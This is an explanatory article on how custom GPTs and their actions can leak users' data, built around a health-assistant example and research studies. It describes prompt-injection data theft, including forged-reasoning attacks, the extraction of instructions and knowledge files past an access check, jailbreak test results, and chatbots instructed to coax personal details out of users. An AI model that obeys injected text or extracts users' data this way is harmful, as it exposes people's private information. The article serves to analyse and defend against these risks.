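# How custom GPTs and similar assistants can leak user data through their instructions and outside connections

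## Custom assistants and the parties who handle a user's data

A custom assistant is a chatbot that a third party has set up for a particular job. The third party writes its standing instructions and may add reference files and connections to outside servers. The main example is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that people can configure and share without writing code. OpenAI supplies the underlying language model. Willison's first impression, described in *Exploring GPTs* (2023), was that custom GPTs were "ChatGPT in a trench coat", meaning the standard model with prewritten prompts. The added setup matters for privacy because it usually comes from someone the user does not know.

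Custom GPTs grew out of plugins, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023 to let ChatGPT call the servers of companies such as Expedia and Slack. The launch post, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), warned that testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to perform prompt injection (explained below) and misuse the information they received. Custom GPTs followed on 6 November 2023, and by January 2024 there were reportedly three million. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* announced that the company planned to retire custom GPTs, with 11 December 2026 as the standard date, and move their work to a new kind of plugin.

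### The parts of a custom GPT

Suppose a small company publishes a health assistant for anyone to use. A user uploads a lab report, asks what a high cholesterol value means, and then asks for an appointment with a nearby doctor. The report contains the user's name, date of birth and about twenty results, including an HIV test that the user did not intend to discuss.

The company is the assistant's builder, the person or organisation that configures it. The builder's main tool is the instructions, a text that the model reads before the user's messages and that the user normally cannot see. According to OpenAI's help page *Creating and editing GPTs*, instructions apply to every conversation and define what the assistant should do, how it should respond and what it should avoid. The health assistant's instructions might tell the model to explain each result in plain language, ask for a convenient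 date and then make the booking. The builder can also attach up to 20 knowledge files of up to 512 MB each as reference material. For the health assistant, these might include a leaflet on normal ranges and a list of partner clinics.

Capabilities are built-in features that the builder switches on. They include web search, image generation, a workspace for longer documents, and the code environment, an isolated container in which ChatGPT runs programs and analyses files. The health assistant could use the code environment to chart the user's cholesterol over several years.

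The builder can connect a custom GPT to other services through apps or actions, but not both at once. An app links ChatGPT to an outside service, often through the user's own account, and could put the appointment in the user's calendar. An action sends requests to an outside server that the builder picks. The web address that receives the requests is called the endpoint, and a machine-readable description called the schema lists the server, its operations and the data fields it accepts. The health assistant uses an action to reach a booking service.

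*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei and Xue, 2025) describes how the model then decides from the schema whether the user's question calls for the outside server, picks an operation, and translates the conversation into the fields that the operation requires. On an ordinary booking website, the patient can leave a field empty, but here the model fills in the fields with the whole lab report in front of it.

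### Why prompt injection works

Wei and Xue write the basic operation of such an assistant as r = f(p ⊕ q). The application joins the instructions p and the user's query q end to end, shown by ⊕, and the model f turns the combined text into the response r. In practice, the combined text includes much more. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model receives its instructions, the user's messages, retrieved content and even its own earlier reasoning as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments that models process. For the health assistant, that stream holds the builder's instructions, the question about cholesterol, the text of the lab report, any web page the assistant has looked up and the booking server's reply.

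Developers try to separate system instructions, user messages and tool output by labeling each stretch of text with a role tag that identifies its source. System instructions take priority over the user's messages, and the model should treat material from a tool, such as a web page, as information rather than as instructions. But the tags are also text in the model's input, and the model has to learn to follow the priorities they mark.

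Prompt injection exploits this weakness through text in a web page, file or server reply that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes the text to a third party, someone who is neither the user nor the AI. A dishonest builder doesn't need prompt injection, because the builder already writes the assistant's instructions.

Telephone networks once had the same kind of fault. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that they carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling, until AT&T moved the signals to a separate channel. Language models may not allow a similar fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that comparing prompt injection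 with earlier injection flaws can mislead, because current models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the agency's advice that defenders should limit the damage prompt injection can do, since the problem may never go away entirely.

Ye and colleagues tested how well role tags determine whose text a model takes a passage to be. They trained a classifier on a model's internal states, using identical passages inside different tags so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put an entire conversation about gardening inside user tags. The classifier still rated the passages written in the style of the model's reasoning as 85% likely to be the model's own reasoning, because their style had overridden the tag.

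A second experiment tested data theft directly. The researchers gave each model access to a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload the file, made to look as if it came from the user. The attack succeeded 0–2% of the time on most of the models, and 26% of the time on one small model. When the researchers added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% for every model. These were OpenAI models from 2025, several of which OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT, so the percentages should not be assumed to apply to the custom GPTs of late 2026. The more useful finding is that resistance to a familiar attack was a poor guide to resistance against an unfamiliar one.

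### What each party can see

At least five parties can have a hand in a single conversation with the health assistant.

| Party | In the example | What the party can see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The patient | The conversation and the assistant's public description, but normally not its instructions |
| Platform | OpenAI | The conversation, the uploaded files, the builder's configuration and the traffic to outside servers |
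| Builder | The company that configured the assistant | Its own configuration, but no transcripts |
| Endpoint operator | The booking service | Whatever arrives in the requests to its server |
| Outsider | The author of a web page that the assistant reads | Nothing, unless a hijacked assistant sends data out |

An employer can be a sixth party. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* states that conversations with GPTs in these workspaces are available in its Compliance Platform, which organisations use for record-keeping and oversight. The OpenAI release notes add that this includes chats an employee has locked with a PIN. An employee who shows a lab report to the health assistant at work has in effect put it in the employer's records.

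OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the current help page, states that builders "cannot view individual conversations", and OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) made a similar promise at launch. The promise covers access to transcripts inside ChatGPT, though many users will take it to mean that the builder learns nothing. The assistant can still copy part of a conversation into a request to a server, and if the builder runs that server, the builder can read the request. The company behind the health assistant could receive a full set of blood results this way.

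OpenAI warns on its help page that relevant parts of a user's input may go to a third-party service, sometimes after an approval prompt, and that OpenAI does not audit or control how the service uses or stores the data. Wei and Xue conclude that the user alone bears the risk of a leak.

### Exfiltration and four threat models

Exfiltration is the transfer of data to a party that the data's owner did not mean to receive it. It helps to think of it as a path. The path begins at a source of private data, such as an uploaded file or a typed message, passes through some feature that can send data out, and ends at a destination outside the user's intent. (Custom GPTs do not use ChatGPT's saved memory, so in the ordinary case the source is something in the current conversation.)

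Users intend to share particular data with particular recipients. The patient wants the booking service to have a name and a preferred date, so sending those is part of the assistant's job, but sending the HIV result to the same server, even in the same request, is exfiltration.

The most systematic account of these paths is *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, FSE 2025), which sorts attacks by who is malicious. In T-1 a malicious GPT attacks a benign user, in T-2 a malicious user attacks a benign GPT, and in T-3 both are malicious. A malicious GPT can exploit all five of the channels the paper identifies for data to enter or leave: conversation, files, the network, commands that run in the code environment, and authentication, which lets a GPT act in a user's outside accounts.

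In *Opening A Pandora's Box*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues used STRIDE, a standard checklist of security threats that runs from spoofing to elevation of privilege, to identify 26 possible attacks. They validated 19 at least partly in real-world settings and held back on some of the others to avoid harming the live system. These figures count possible attacks and don't measure how often they happened. The first version of the paper, dated 31 December 2023, has the same totals, so the tests date from the platform's first weeks.

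For the narrower question of how a user's data escapes, four threat models are more useful than three.

A malicious builder sets up the assistant to collect data. Tao and colleagues give the example of a GPT that corrects tax forms and secretly sends the user's Social Security number elsewhere. In a related demonstration, a GPT checked the grammar of a tax document while copying its contents into one of the builder's files, and the user saw only the corrected text. Tao and colleagues argue that their results contradict ChatGPT's notice that builders "can't view your chats", but the file demonstration alone doesn't fully support that claim. The paper found that separate sessions ran on machines with different identifiers, which suggests that a copy made in one session might stay there, a limitation that doesn't apply to data sent over the network.

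An honest builder can also cause a leak if the endpoint collects more than the task requires. For example, the developer of the booking action might have added a field for the patient's whole message to make testing easier, then never removed it. The blood results would then sit in a server log that an intruder could steal. The FSE scheme labels the combination of a benign GPT and a benign user "Harmony", so it doesn't account for this case, though that combination may well be the most common of the four. Among 1,568 GPTs with external services, Wei and Xue found 738 that collected users' queries. They judged that only eight collected personal data their functions did not need, but a free-text query can contain anything the user mentions.

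An outsider may hijack an assistant through prompt injection even when the builder and the booking service have done nothing wrong. The patient asks about cholesterol, the assistant searches the web, and one of the pages it finds contains planted instructions to send the lab report to a stranger. Tao and colleagues include a related attack in their T-2 category, in which a malicious user studies how a GPT searches the web, then creates pages that its searches are likely to return to other people.

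Finally, a user may extract the builder's files, which harms the builder and anyone whose data the files contain. If the health company had uploaded real patient records as sample material, any visitor to the assistant could obtain them.

### Extraction of knowledge files

Builders have often treated instructions and knowledge files as confidential, but there is strong evidence that outsiders can obtain them. Wei and Xue obtained the instructions of 98.8% of the 10,000 custom GPTs they tested. An earlier five-month study of the top 10,000 GPT apps, which *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) summarises, found that nearly 90% were exposed. Stolen instructions are mainly a commercial loss to the builder, but an outsider can also learn from them how an assistant searches and which servers it uses.

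Files can hold other people's data, and Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide the most thorough evidence of how they leak in *When GPT Spills the Tea*. They examined the public records of 651,022 GPTs as of July 2024 and found that 154,870 of them, about 24%, had knowledge files. The five routes by which files leaked included the store's records, which showed the number and types of files. The messages that ChatGPT's servers sent to the user's browser at the start of a conversation gave file names and sizes. Later messages often contained the text itself, which affected 55.3% of the files in the GPTs they tested. Users could also ask the assistant about its files, though it sometimes invented the answers.

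The fifth route, the code environment, exposed the original files. OpenAI had an access check that stopped ordinary users from downloading a builder's files, but Shen and colleagues found a way around it. They tried it on 450 randomly chosen GPTs with knowledge files. Files leaked from 284 of the 296 that had the code environment switched on (95.95%), and from none of the other 154. Applying that rate to every GPT with knowledge files and the code environment, they estimated that about 80,000 were at risk.

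The researchers reviewed 566 PDFs and labelled 163 as copyright infringements, including commercial textbooks and internal documents of a listed company. They were looking for copyrighted material, so the review does not show how many files held customers' records. They say that with medical records, even leaking a file's identifier could be unacceptable, but they do not report finding any such records.

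Switching off the code environment stops users from downloading the original files, but it also removes the charts and calculations that depend on it, and the text can still leak by the other routes. Builders can also add a line to the instructions that forbids disclosure, though results are uneven. Shen and colleagues tried three such lines. One worked alone but failed completely when combined with ordinary instructions. The best, which explicitly prohibited downloading and copying, still let through a quarter of the files in one of its four tests. OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report, but Shen and colleagues do not mention a fix. It is safest for builders to assume that any user can read whatever goes into a knowledge file, and patient records should never go into one.

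## What the builder's instructions can do, and what review catches

Knowledge files expose the builder's data to users. Instructions create the opposite risk, because a builder can use them to make the assistant ask users for their own data. This works without any technical flaw, as long as the user answers.

### Why the model follows the builder

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, gives each instruction an authority level based on its source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that these levels determine which instruction a model should prioritize when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The platform's rules come first, the developer's instructions second and the user's third. The builder of a custom GPT is in roughly the developer's position, one level above the user.

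*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version of the rules, explains that files, web pages and server replies rank below all of these. If a web page tells the health assistant to ask for the patient's employer before it explains a result, that is prompt injection and the model should ignore it. The model should normally obey the same sentence if it appears in the builder's instructions.

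There are good reasons for this ranking. For example, a company that sets up an assistant for billing questions needs it to stay on billing, even when a user wants help with homework. But under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model should obey developers and users except where an instruction falls into specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer, such as advice that would help someone commit a violent act. A question about a date of birth rarely appears to fall into these categories.

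Builders therefore have a lot of control over how a conversation goes. They can give the assistant a persona, such as a kind nurse with plenty of time, and have it ask for the user's age and home town before it explains anything. They can also give it pretexts for its questions. Some normal ranges for blood tests do depend on age and sex, so a patient has no reason to doubt a question about either. The assistant can then ask about the patient's employer, with a vaguer excuse about stress at work.

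Good questions get users to reveal more, but the builder still has to get the answers out of ChatGPT. The simplest way to do that is with an action.

### An experiment with chatbots designed to pry

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how readily people answer such questions. They built 12 chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three openly available models, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 and one model from Mistral. They recruited 600 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each to one chatbot. After excluding people who had barely chatted or answered the survey carelessly, they had 502 participants, 40 to 45 per chatbot.

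Participants could talk about whatever they liked. The researchers first told them only that the study was about their experience with the chatbot, then explained its real purpose at the end and let anyone withdraw.

The models declined when the researchers simply told them to collect personal information, but agreed when given a role in which such questions seemed part of the job. The researchers then added one of three strategies for encouraging people to talk, and gave a fourth group of chatbots ordinary instructions for comparison.

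| Chatbot | What its instructions called for | Personal data disclosed | Participants' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary conversation | Almost none in most conversations | Low perceived risk |
| Direct | Open requests for personal data at every turn | The most, about level with user-benefit | Higher perceived risk, more false or partial answers |
| User-benefit | A useful answer first, then a request for data | The most, about level with direct | Higher perceived risk, more false or partial answers |
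| Reciprocal | A useful answer, empathy, relatable stories and a promise of confidentiality, along with the request | Less than direct, but far more than benign | About as much trust as the benign chatbot |

The researchers counted the disclosures with software that looked for 103 kinds of personal information. Its results closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 60 conversations. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, while health conditions and income were less common.

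In the study, more than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed some personal data, compared with 24% of those given an ordinary form that asked for it in return for a more personalised chat. More than 80% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot answered every request, compared with 6% of those given the form.

The best strategy depends on what the collector wants. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most data from users, with no significant difference between them. This is probably partly because the direct chatbot often answered the user's question before asking its own, without being instructed to.

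But some of that data was false. The researchers checked a sample of participants against Prolific's records and confirmed that 40 had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot and only four to a reciprocal one. People also disliked the blunter questioning. One participant said of the direct chatbot, "I felt like I was being interrogated", and discomfort appeared in about a third of its conversations. A few people found the reciprocal chatbot's relatable stories inauthentic, but most described it as supportive.

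Zhan and colleagues conclude that reciprocity is the most effective strategy. It didn't collect the most data, but it is probably the most effective for a builder who wants accurate answers and no complaints.

The larger Llama model also obtained more data than either of the smaller models. Participants noticed that it asked for a lot, but they did not rate it as a greater privacy risk. The Mistral model often stopped asking questions after two or three exchanges and just answered the user. These results suggest that a model that follows instructions more faithfully will also be more useful to a malicious builder, unless its developer has trained it to refuse.

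The researchers ran these chatbots on university servers, not as custom GPTs, and could read every conversation. They used open models to keep participants' data on those servers. They also compared the models with GPT-4o on invented conversations and found the responses very similar, but they used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI's current models may refuse more of these instructions. Paid volunteers may also behave differently from a patient with a worrying blood test, who has more to hide but also a stronger reason to answer.

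### Fake GPTs that led users to malware

Criminals have used custom GPTs in a cruder way. In September 2026, the security company Huntress uncovered a campaign built around a GPT called "Plus 5.6". People who searched Google for "chatgpt" could reach it through a sponsored result, according to Palmer's *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (2026). The name made it look like an official model. Its web address was also genuine, because custom GPTs run on the real ChatGPT site, as The News International's *Report reveals fake ChatGPT model hiding malware* (2026) points out.

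The GPT showed a notice that the model had limited availability on the main site, and a link to a "backup domain". The link opened a fake version of the check that Cloudflare, a web security company, uses to tell people from bots. To pass, visitors had to paste a command into their computer and run it. This trick, known as ClickFix, often gets past security software because victims run the command themselves.

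The command led to the installation of a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an attacker spy on and control a computer remotely. Keverenge (2026) reports in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* that the trojan could access files, the screen, the webcam and the microphone, among other things. It could also send data to a server the attackers ran.

Huntress linked at least 40 infections to the campaign and reported the GPT to OpenAI. The GPT was gone by 25 September, but Palmer writes that the researchers had already found another from the same campaign.

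Inside ChatGPT, the attack needed little more than instructions that produced a false notice and a link. The victims' data left from their own computers, so controls on what ChatGPT sends out would not have prevented the leak.

Other AI sites have the same problem. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a July 2026 campaign that hit more than 29 organisations through a fake download page hosted on the website of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In December 2025, attackers pushed shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations to the top of search results for a common computer problem, and following the advice in them installed software that steals passwords. Huntress found that providers may remove such pages within hours or days, but that can still be long enough to attract many visitors.

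The Huntress cases involve real victims, but malware stole their data. The people who confided in Zhan's chatbots were volunteers in a study. Neither source documents a public custom GPT that got users to reveal personal data and then passed it on.

### What a builder needs in order to publish

OpenAI's usage policies set the first limit on what builders can offer the public. In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues sorted the company's rules for GPTs into 11 forbidden areas, including fraud, malware and privacy violations. This study is separate from their work on knowledge files.

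According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs*, a builder who wants to publish a GPT needs a completed profile, a category where the store requires one, and a privacy policy URL for any public action. A moderation or policy review can block the GPT. The builder can sometimes appeal, but cannot edit, update or share the GPT while the appeal is pending. Using apps can also prevent public sharing, so public GPTs usually connect to outside services through actions.

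Published GPTs can appear in the GPT Store, a searchable catalogue that OpenAI opened in January 2024. In March, after repeated questions about political chatbots in the store, OpenAI announced a new review system that combined human and automated checks. It added that users could also report GPTs. The Decoder's *OpenAI GPT Store has a problem with political chatbots and spam* (2024) found that political chatbots were still on offer. OpenAI has not published the details of the review, so outsiders must judge it mainly by what gets through. For example, a researcher's demonstration GPT called "Thief" passed the publication check after a rewording.

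A builder's verified identity shows that the builder controls an account or website, but not that the builder is honest. Builders can link a LinkedIn, GitHub or X account by logging in to it, and a website by adding a record to its domain settings. Shen and colleagues found that builders of rule-breaking GPTs were slightly more likely than others to link a LinkedIn account (7.77% against 5.45%), and more than twice as likely to link one from GitHub or X.

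As of December 2026, few people can publish a new GPT. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish them, and creation in the affected Enterprise workspaces ended on 26 October. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, are an exception. People can still use existing GPTs until OpenAI retires them, and builders who meet the usual requirements can still edit any they have not yet moved to the new format. The owner of a popular GPT could therefore rewrite its instructions, subject to whatever checks OpenAI applies to edits.

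### Misused GPTs and their removal

Shen and colleagues made the largest measurement of what got past these checks. Their system, GPTracker, searched the GPT Store for 10,000 common English words every two weeks between March and October 2024 and collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions for signs that it broke OpenAI's rules. Two researchers then read the 3,166 GPTs that scored above a threshold and counted only those they both judged to be violations.

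The method found 2,051 misused GPTs from 1,634 builders, or about 0.27% of the total. This is best read as a minimum, because the method could catch only GPTs that advertised their purpose. Even among those, the threshold missed about one in six violations in a test sample.

Most of the violations have little to do with users' data. The largest groups were illegal activity (710 GPTs) and fraud (544), while only 50 GPTs fell under privacy violations. Words such as "find", "scrape" and "search" were typical of those 50, which suggests they were mostly tools for looking up other people. A GPT that secretly collected data from its own users would probably have a harmless description, and so would not appear in the count.

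On 11 September 2024, the researchers reported 1,804 of the GPTs to OpenAI. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) had disappeared, the largest wave of removals in the data. OpenAI could evidently act quickly once it had a list, but many of these GPTs had been in the store for months by then. According to Gizmodo's *Porn Generators, Cheating Tools, and Expert Medical Advice*, pornography generators, deepfake tools and betting assistants also disappeared from the store after the outlet sent OpenAI a list of more than 100 GPTs.

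User reports are a weaker safeguard against GPTs that collect data, because they depend on someone noticing a problem. Users may not notice one if they like the chatbot. People who talked to Zhan's reciprocal chatbot gave up a good deal of personal information and mostly enjoyed the conversation. People who look for a cheating tool are also unlikely to report one when they find it.

Shen and colleagues found five builders who created a similar GPT after their first was removed. One builder's GPT, which had "JAILBROKEN" in its title, disappeared around the end of July 2024. On 3 August, the builder created another with the same name minus that word.

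The researchers also checked the websites linked to GPTs for signs that builders had hidden their intentions. They ran 26,275 domains through VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 90 security companies, and counted a domain as malicious if at least four of them flagged it. Fifty domains met that standard and appeared on 446 GPTs. Most of the warnings were for malware or phishing, which tricks people into handing over passwords or money.

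One builder had made 80 GPTs on subjects from programming to logo design, all linked to the same suspected malware site. People had used these GPTs 139,435 times, but that number doesn't show how many people clicked the link or were harmed.

### Weakly protected GPTs

A GPT with an honest builder can still do harmful things for a hostile user. To measure how easily this happens, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe by Design?*, sent GPTs seven kinds of hostile prompt, including requests for the builder's instructions, a phishing email or malicious code. They drew a random 5% sample from a catalogue of 349,000 GPTs, of which 14,904 still worked. The paper presents this as the number tested, but its percentages are based on 4,648 GPTs, because the researchers used only 200 from each of the two largest categories.

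| Test | Share of GPTs that failed |
|---|---|
| Forbidden request presented as role-play | 96.51% |
| Disclosure of the builder's instructions | 92.90% |
| Phishing email | 91.22% |
| Deceptive message to steal a login | 80.08% |
| Malicious code | 69.47% |
| Forbidden request phrased in reverse | 51.38% |
| Order to drop all rules | 5.98% |

In the seven named store categories, 31.36% of GPTs failed six of the seven tests, and another 2.47% failed all of them. Only 20 GPTs, or 0.47%, passed every test. Less popular GPTs were generally weaker, but the most popular ones also had high failure rates.

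These figures show what a hostile user can get from a GPT, but they don't measure how well users' data is protected from a hostile builder. A GPT that writes a phishing email for one user doesn't reveal another user's lab report. The results also show that OpenAI allowed GPTs into its store that could not withstand well-known kinds of misuse, and they support Wei and Xue's finding that builders cannot rely on keeping their instructions secret.

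Ogundoyin and colleagues argue that customisation makes models less safe, since OpenAI's standard models failed fewer of the same tests. GPT-4o, for example, failed only the role-play test. But the custom GPTs may not have run on GPT-4o, so comparing them with it may be unfair. When the researchers asked the strongest and weakest GPTs which model they used, those that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, though such answers are not very reliable. Standard GPT-4 had failed three tests. Because strong and weak GPTs named the same models, the researchers attribute the difference between them to protective instructions that some builders had added.

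### What the text cannot show

Reading a GPT's instructions can expose some bad builders. Shen and colleagues extracted the instructions of a GPT that offered advice on crossing borders illegally, and found that they contained a widely known jailbreak, a text designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. Any reviewer who read them should have recognised it. *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), an early laboratory demonstration that a malicious GPT could pose as a helpful one, concluded that simple techniques were very effective at detecting such GPTs.

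That conclusion is too optimistic for cases where the harm happens on an outside server. Suppose the health assistant's instructions tell it to send the patient's question and preferred date to the booking service. An honest builder would write the same instructions. The service could use the question to find the right doctor or sell it to an advertiser. The schema does not control what the server does with the data, and OpenAI's reviewers cannot see the software that does.

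Checking the server's address doesn't show whether the server is safe. Shen and colleagues also scanned the addresses behind actions, 90 from misused GPTs and 500 from a random sample of ordinary ones, and VirusTotal flagged none of them. The researchers caution that the scan might miss a server that returns malicious content only in response to certain requests. It would be even less likely to detect a server that works normally but keeps a copy of every blood test it receives.

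A server can also supply content that never appears in the instructions. One GPT used an action to display adult material from a Japanese website, bypassing both the site's regional restrictions and OpenAI's safeguards. Among misused GPTs in the illegal-activity group, those that called an outside server answered all the test questions, while those that used no tools answered 77%. This evidence is thin because only 22 GPTs across all the groups relied on outside servers alone. It is also mixed, since GPTs in the economic-harm group answered less often with a server than without one, and some of the servers had failed to respond.

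Approval also covers a GPT only as it was when reviewed. A month later, the booking service could start selling patients' questions without changing its address or the fields in its schema, so a reviewer who compared the two versions would find no difference. Three builders in the GPTracker study used a related trick, displaying web addresses that VirusTotal rated harmless but that redirected visitors to malicious sites. One of them used 21 GPTs on subjects such as cryptocurrency and quantum computing, with promises of free registration and high profits, to steer people towards a phishing site.

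Shen and colleagues recommend that platforms check where such links lead, keep a record of builders' past behaviour, and regularly test suspicious GPTs to see whether they behave worse than the standard model. The researchers could not test the whole store themselves, because their accounts' usage limits meant that asking every GPT one question would have taken four to six years. OpenAI could test far more. But a tester who books an appointment through the health assistant sees only the confirmation, which would look the same whether or not the server had also kept the lab report.

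## How an action sends data to an outside server

A tester of the health assistant sees only the confirmation because OpenAI's servers, not the tester's browser, exchange data with the booking service. The model chooses an operation from the builder's schema and fills in its fields, and the user may then see an approval prompt. OpenAI's servers send the request, and the reply becomes part of the conversation. How much of the patient's data leaves ChatGPT depends mostly on which fields the schema contains and whether the patient can check them before the request is sent.

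### From the schema to the request

OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* says builders can add a schema by pasting it into the editor, importing it from a web address or starting from a built-in example. The schema describes each operation and field in ordinary language, and the model relies on these descriptions. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* limits an operation's description to 300 characters and a field's to 700. A builder can fit about a hundred words into 700 characters, which is enough to ask for more than the field's name suggests.

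*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) explains that ChatGPT loads these descriptions when a user starts using the GPT. The descriptions go into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, so the booking operation is available before the patient asks for an appointment. To write the request, the model uses what OpenAI's *GPT Actions* calls function calling, a feature that produces the structured data a server expects.

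OpenAI advises builders not to write descriptions that encourage the model to use an action when the user hasn't asked for that kind of service. For example, a description shouldn't tell the model to offer a to-do list whenever the user mentions a task. But this advice is listed as a best practice, and a builder who wants more data can ignore it.

A much simplified schema for the booking service might look like this:

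```
Server:      booking.example
Operation:   POST /appointments
Description: Book an appointment with a nearby doctor
Fields:
  postcode   Area where the patient wants to be seen
  date       Preferred date
```

Web requests usually use POST to submit data and GET to look something up. According to a guide from Brigham Young University, ChatGPT gets the endpoint by adding the path that follows the word POST to the server's address.

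Suppose the patient writes, "I'm worried about my cholesterol. I've had chest pains since I lost my job in May, and I haven't told my husband. Can you book me a doctor near LS6 on 10 December?" The model needs only a postcode and a date to complete the request. Now suppose the builder adds a third field called "reason", with the description "Why the patient wants to see a doctor".

| Fact in the message | Schema with postcode and date | Schema with a "reason" field as well |
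|---|---|---|
| Postcode area LS6 | Leaves | Leaves |
| 10 December | Leaves | Leaves |
| Worry about cholesterol | Stays | Very likely leaves |
| Chest pains | Stays | Very likely leaves |
| Job loss in May | Stays | May leave |
| Husband doesn't know | Stays | May leave |

The right-hand column is uncertain because the model writes the reason itself. It might write "cholesterol check" or copy the whole message. It can also draw on the lab report, which is part of the same conversation, so it could send the HIV result to the outside server even though the patient never typed it.

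A doctor's office can use the reason for a visit. The builder could offer a fixed set of choices, such as "routine", "urgent" and "follow-up". That would be enough to book the right kind of appointment, and the field couldn't include anything about the husband. Many builders use broader fields. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* found that about 35% of the fields it examined could carry sensitive or identifying information.

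A field's name also doesn't guarantee what goes into it. Unless the schema restricts the format, a text field called "postcode" can hold any text, and the model may put other information there if the description or the builder's instructions call for it.

The builder can also ask for the lab report itself. OpenAI's *Sending and returning files with GPT Actions* says that a POST request can include up to ten files from the conversation, including user uploads, images that ChatGPT generated and files that it made in the code environment. The server receives a link to each file that works for five minutes. The time limit helps if someone else finds the link later, but the server can download the report immediately and keep it. The server would then have the patient's name, date of birth and all twenty or so results, even if the other fields were narrow.

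### What accompanies the request

OpenAI's servers send the request over an encrypted connection. The encryption protects it from someone listening in on the network, but not from the booking service, which has to read it. Because the request comes from OpenAI's internet addresses, the booking service doesn't see the address of the patient's phone or computer. The patient's own network traffic won't show the request either.

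A request and its reply can each contain almost 100,000 characters. This limit keeps the system running smoothly but does little to protect privacy, because an ordinary lab report would fit many times over.

Web requests also carry headers, short labelled lines that accompany the main data. An OpenAI employee announced two identifiers that would be sent with every request in *Consistent conversation id in a header?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from the time of the 2023 plugins. One identifies the conversation, and the other identifies the user across conversations but expires every 24 hours.

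Developers have since reported that custom GPTs send these identifiers too, with some differences. One found that the temporary user ID was different for each custom GPT (*Is 'openai-ephemeral-user-id' unique per Custom GPT?*). Another found that both identifiers differed even between two actions in the same session (*Sticky cross-action ChatGPT UI sessions*). A third received the conversation ID but not a location header that plugins had used, and was advised to ask for the location in a field instead (*Openai-subdivision-1-iso-code is missing for actions*).

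These observations come from individual developers, and the identifiers don't appear in the production notes, so OpenAI may have changed them. If they still work this way, the booking service can link several requests from the same conversation, combining a postcode from one and a medical specialty from another into a single record. It could also recognise a patient who came back the same afternoon. Two unrelated services would find it harder to match their records using the identifiers alone, but could do so easily if the fields included a name or email address.

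If the user has signed in to the service, the request also includes a token that identifies the account. Builders can't add arbitrary headers, though they can name the header that holds an API key.

### When ChatGPT asks for approval

The approval prompt is the user's main chance to stop a request. The builder can influence how often it appears by marking each operation in the schema as consequential or not.

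If the builder marks an operation as consequential, ChatGPT must ask the user for approval every time. If the builder marks it as not consequential, ChatGPT also offers an "always allow" button. If the builder leaves the setting out, ChatGPT treats GET requests as not consequential and all others as consequential. The health assistant's booking operation uses POST, so by default the patient would have to approve each booking.

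The builder can change when the GPT asks the user for confirmation. In *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, another forum thread, a developer marked a POST request as not consequential and reported that it worked. Builders may have innocent reasons for doing so. In *Custom GPTs*, a developer whose GPT sent short pieces of text to a server wanted to stop it from asking for confirmation every time. But a dishonest builder can use the same setting, so the user's protection from the builder depends partly on the builder's cooperation.

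The distinction is also based more on side effects than on privacy. OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. A search doesn't spend money or change anything on the server, but it still sends the search terms. If the health assistant uses a GET request to look for an HIV specialist near LS6, the default setting lets the patient turn off future approval prompts. A booking that sends only a postcode and a date would need approval every time, even though it reveals much less.

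*Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators* (Ma, Maidhof and colleagues, 2025) lists three choices in the prompt: allow the request once, always allow it, or decline. It describes "always allow" as ongoing permission for that GPT. The patient might choose it after seeing a harmless search for clinics near LS6. Later searches could then include symptoms or a diagnosis without another prompt, unless the builder had marked them as consequential.

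The developer in the *Custom GPTs* thread quoted the dialog as "Custom GPT wants to share this info with…". The wording makes clear that data is about to leave ChatGPT and indicates a recipient. A patient who sees a long paragraph in the "reason" field can decline, but the dialog can't show what the booking service will do with the reason.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, uses the same setting. Microsoft also lets developers customise the text of the confirmation prompt. This can make a technical request easier to understand, but the developer asking for the data can then influence how the request is described.

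Data may have been sent even if the user saw no permission prompt. Ma and colleagues write that every action requires permission, but their interviews took place in 2024. On its current help page, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT may ask for permission, depending on the type of action and how the builder set up the GPT.

### Whether users understand what they approve

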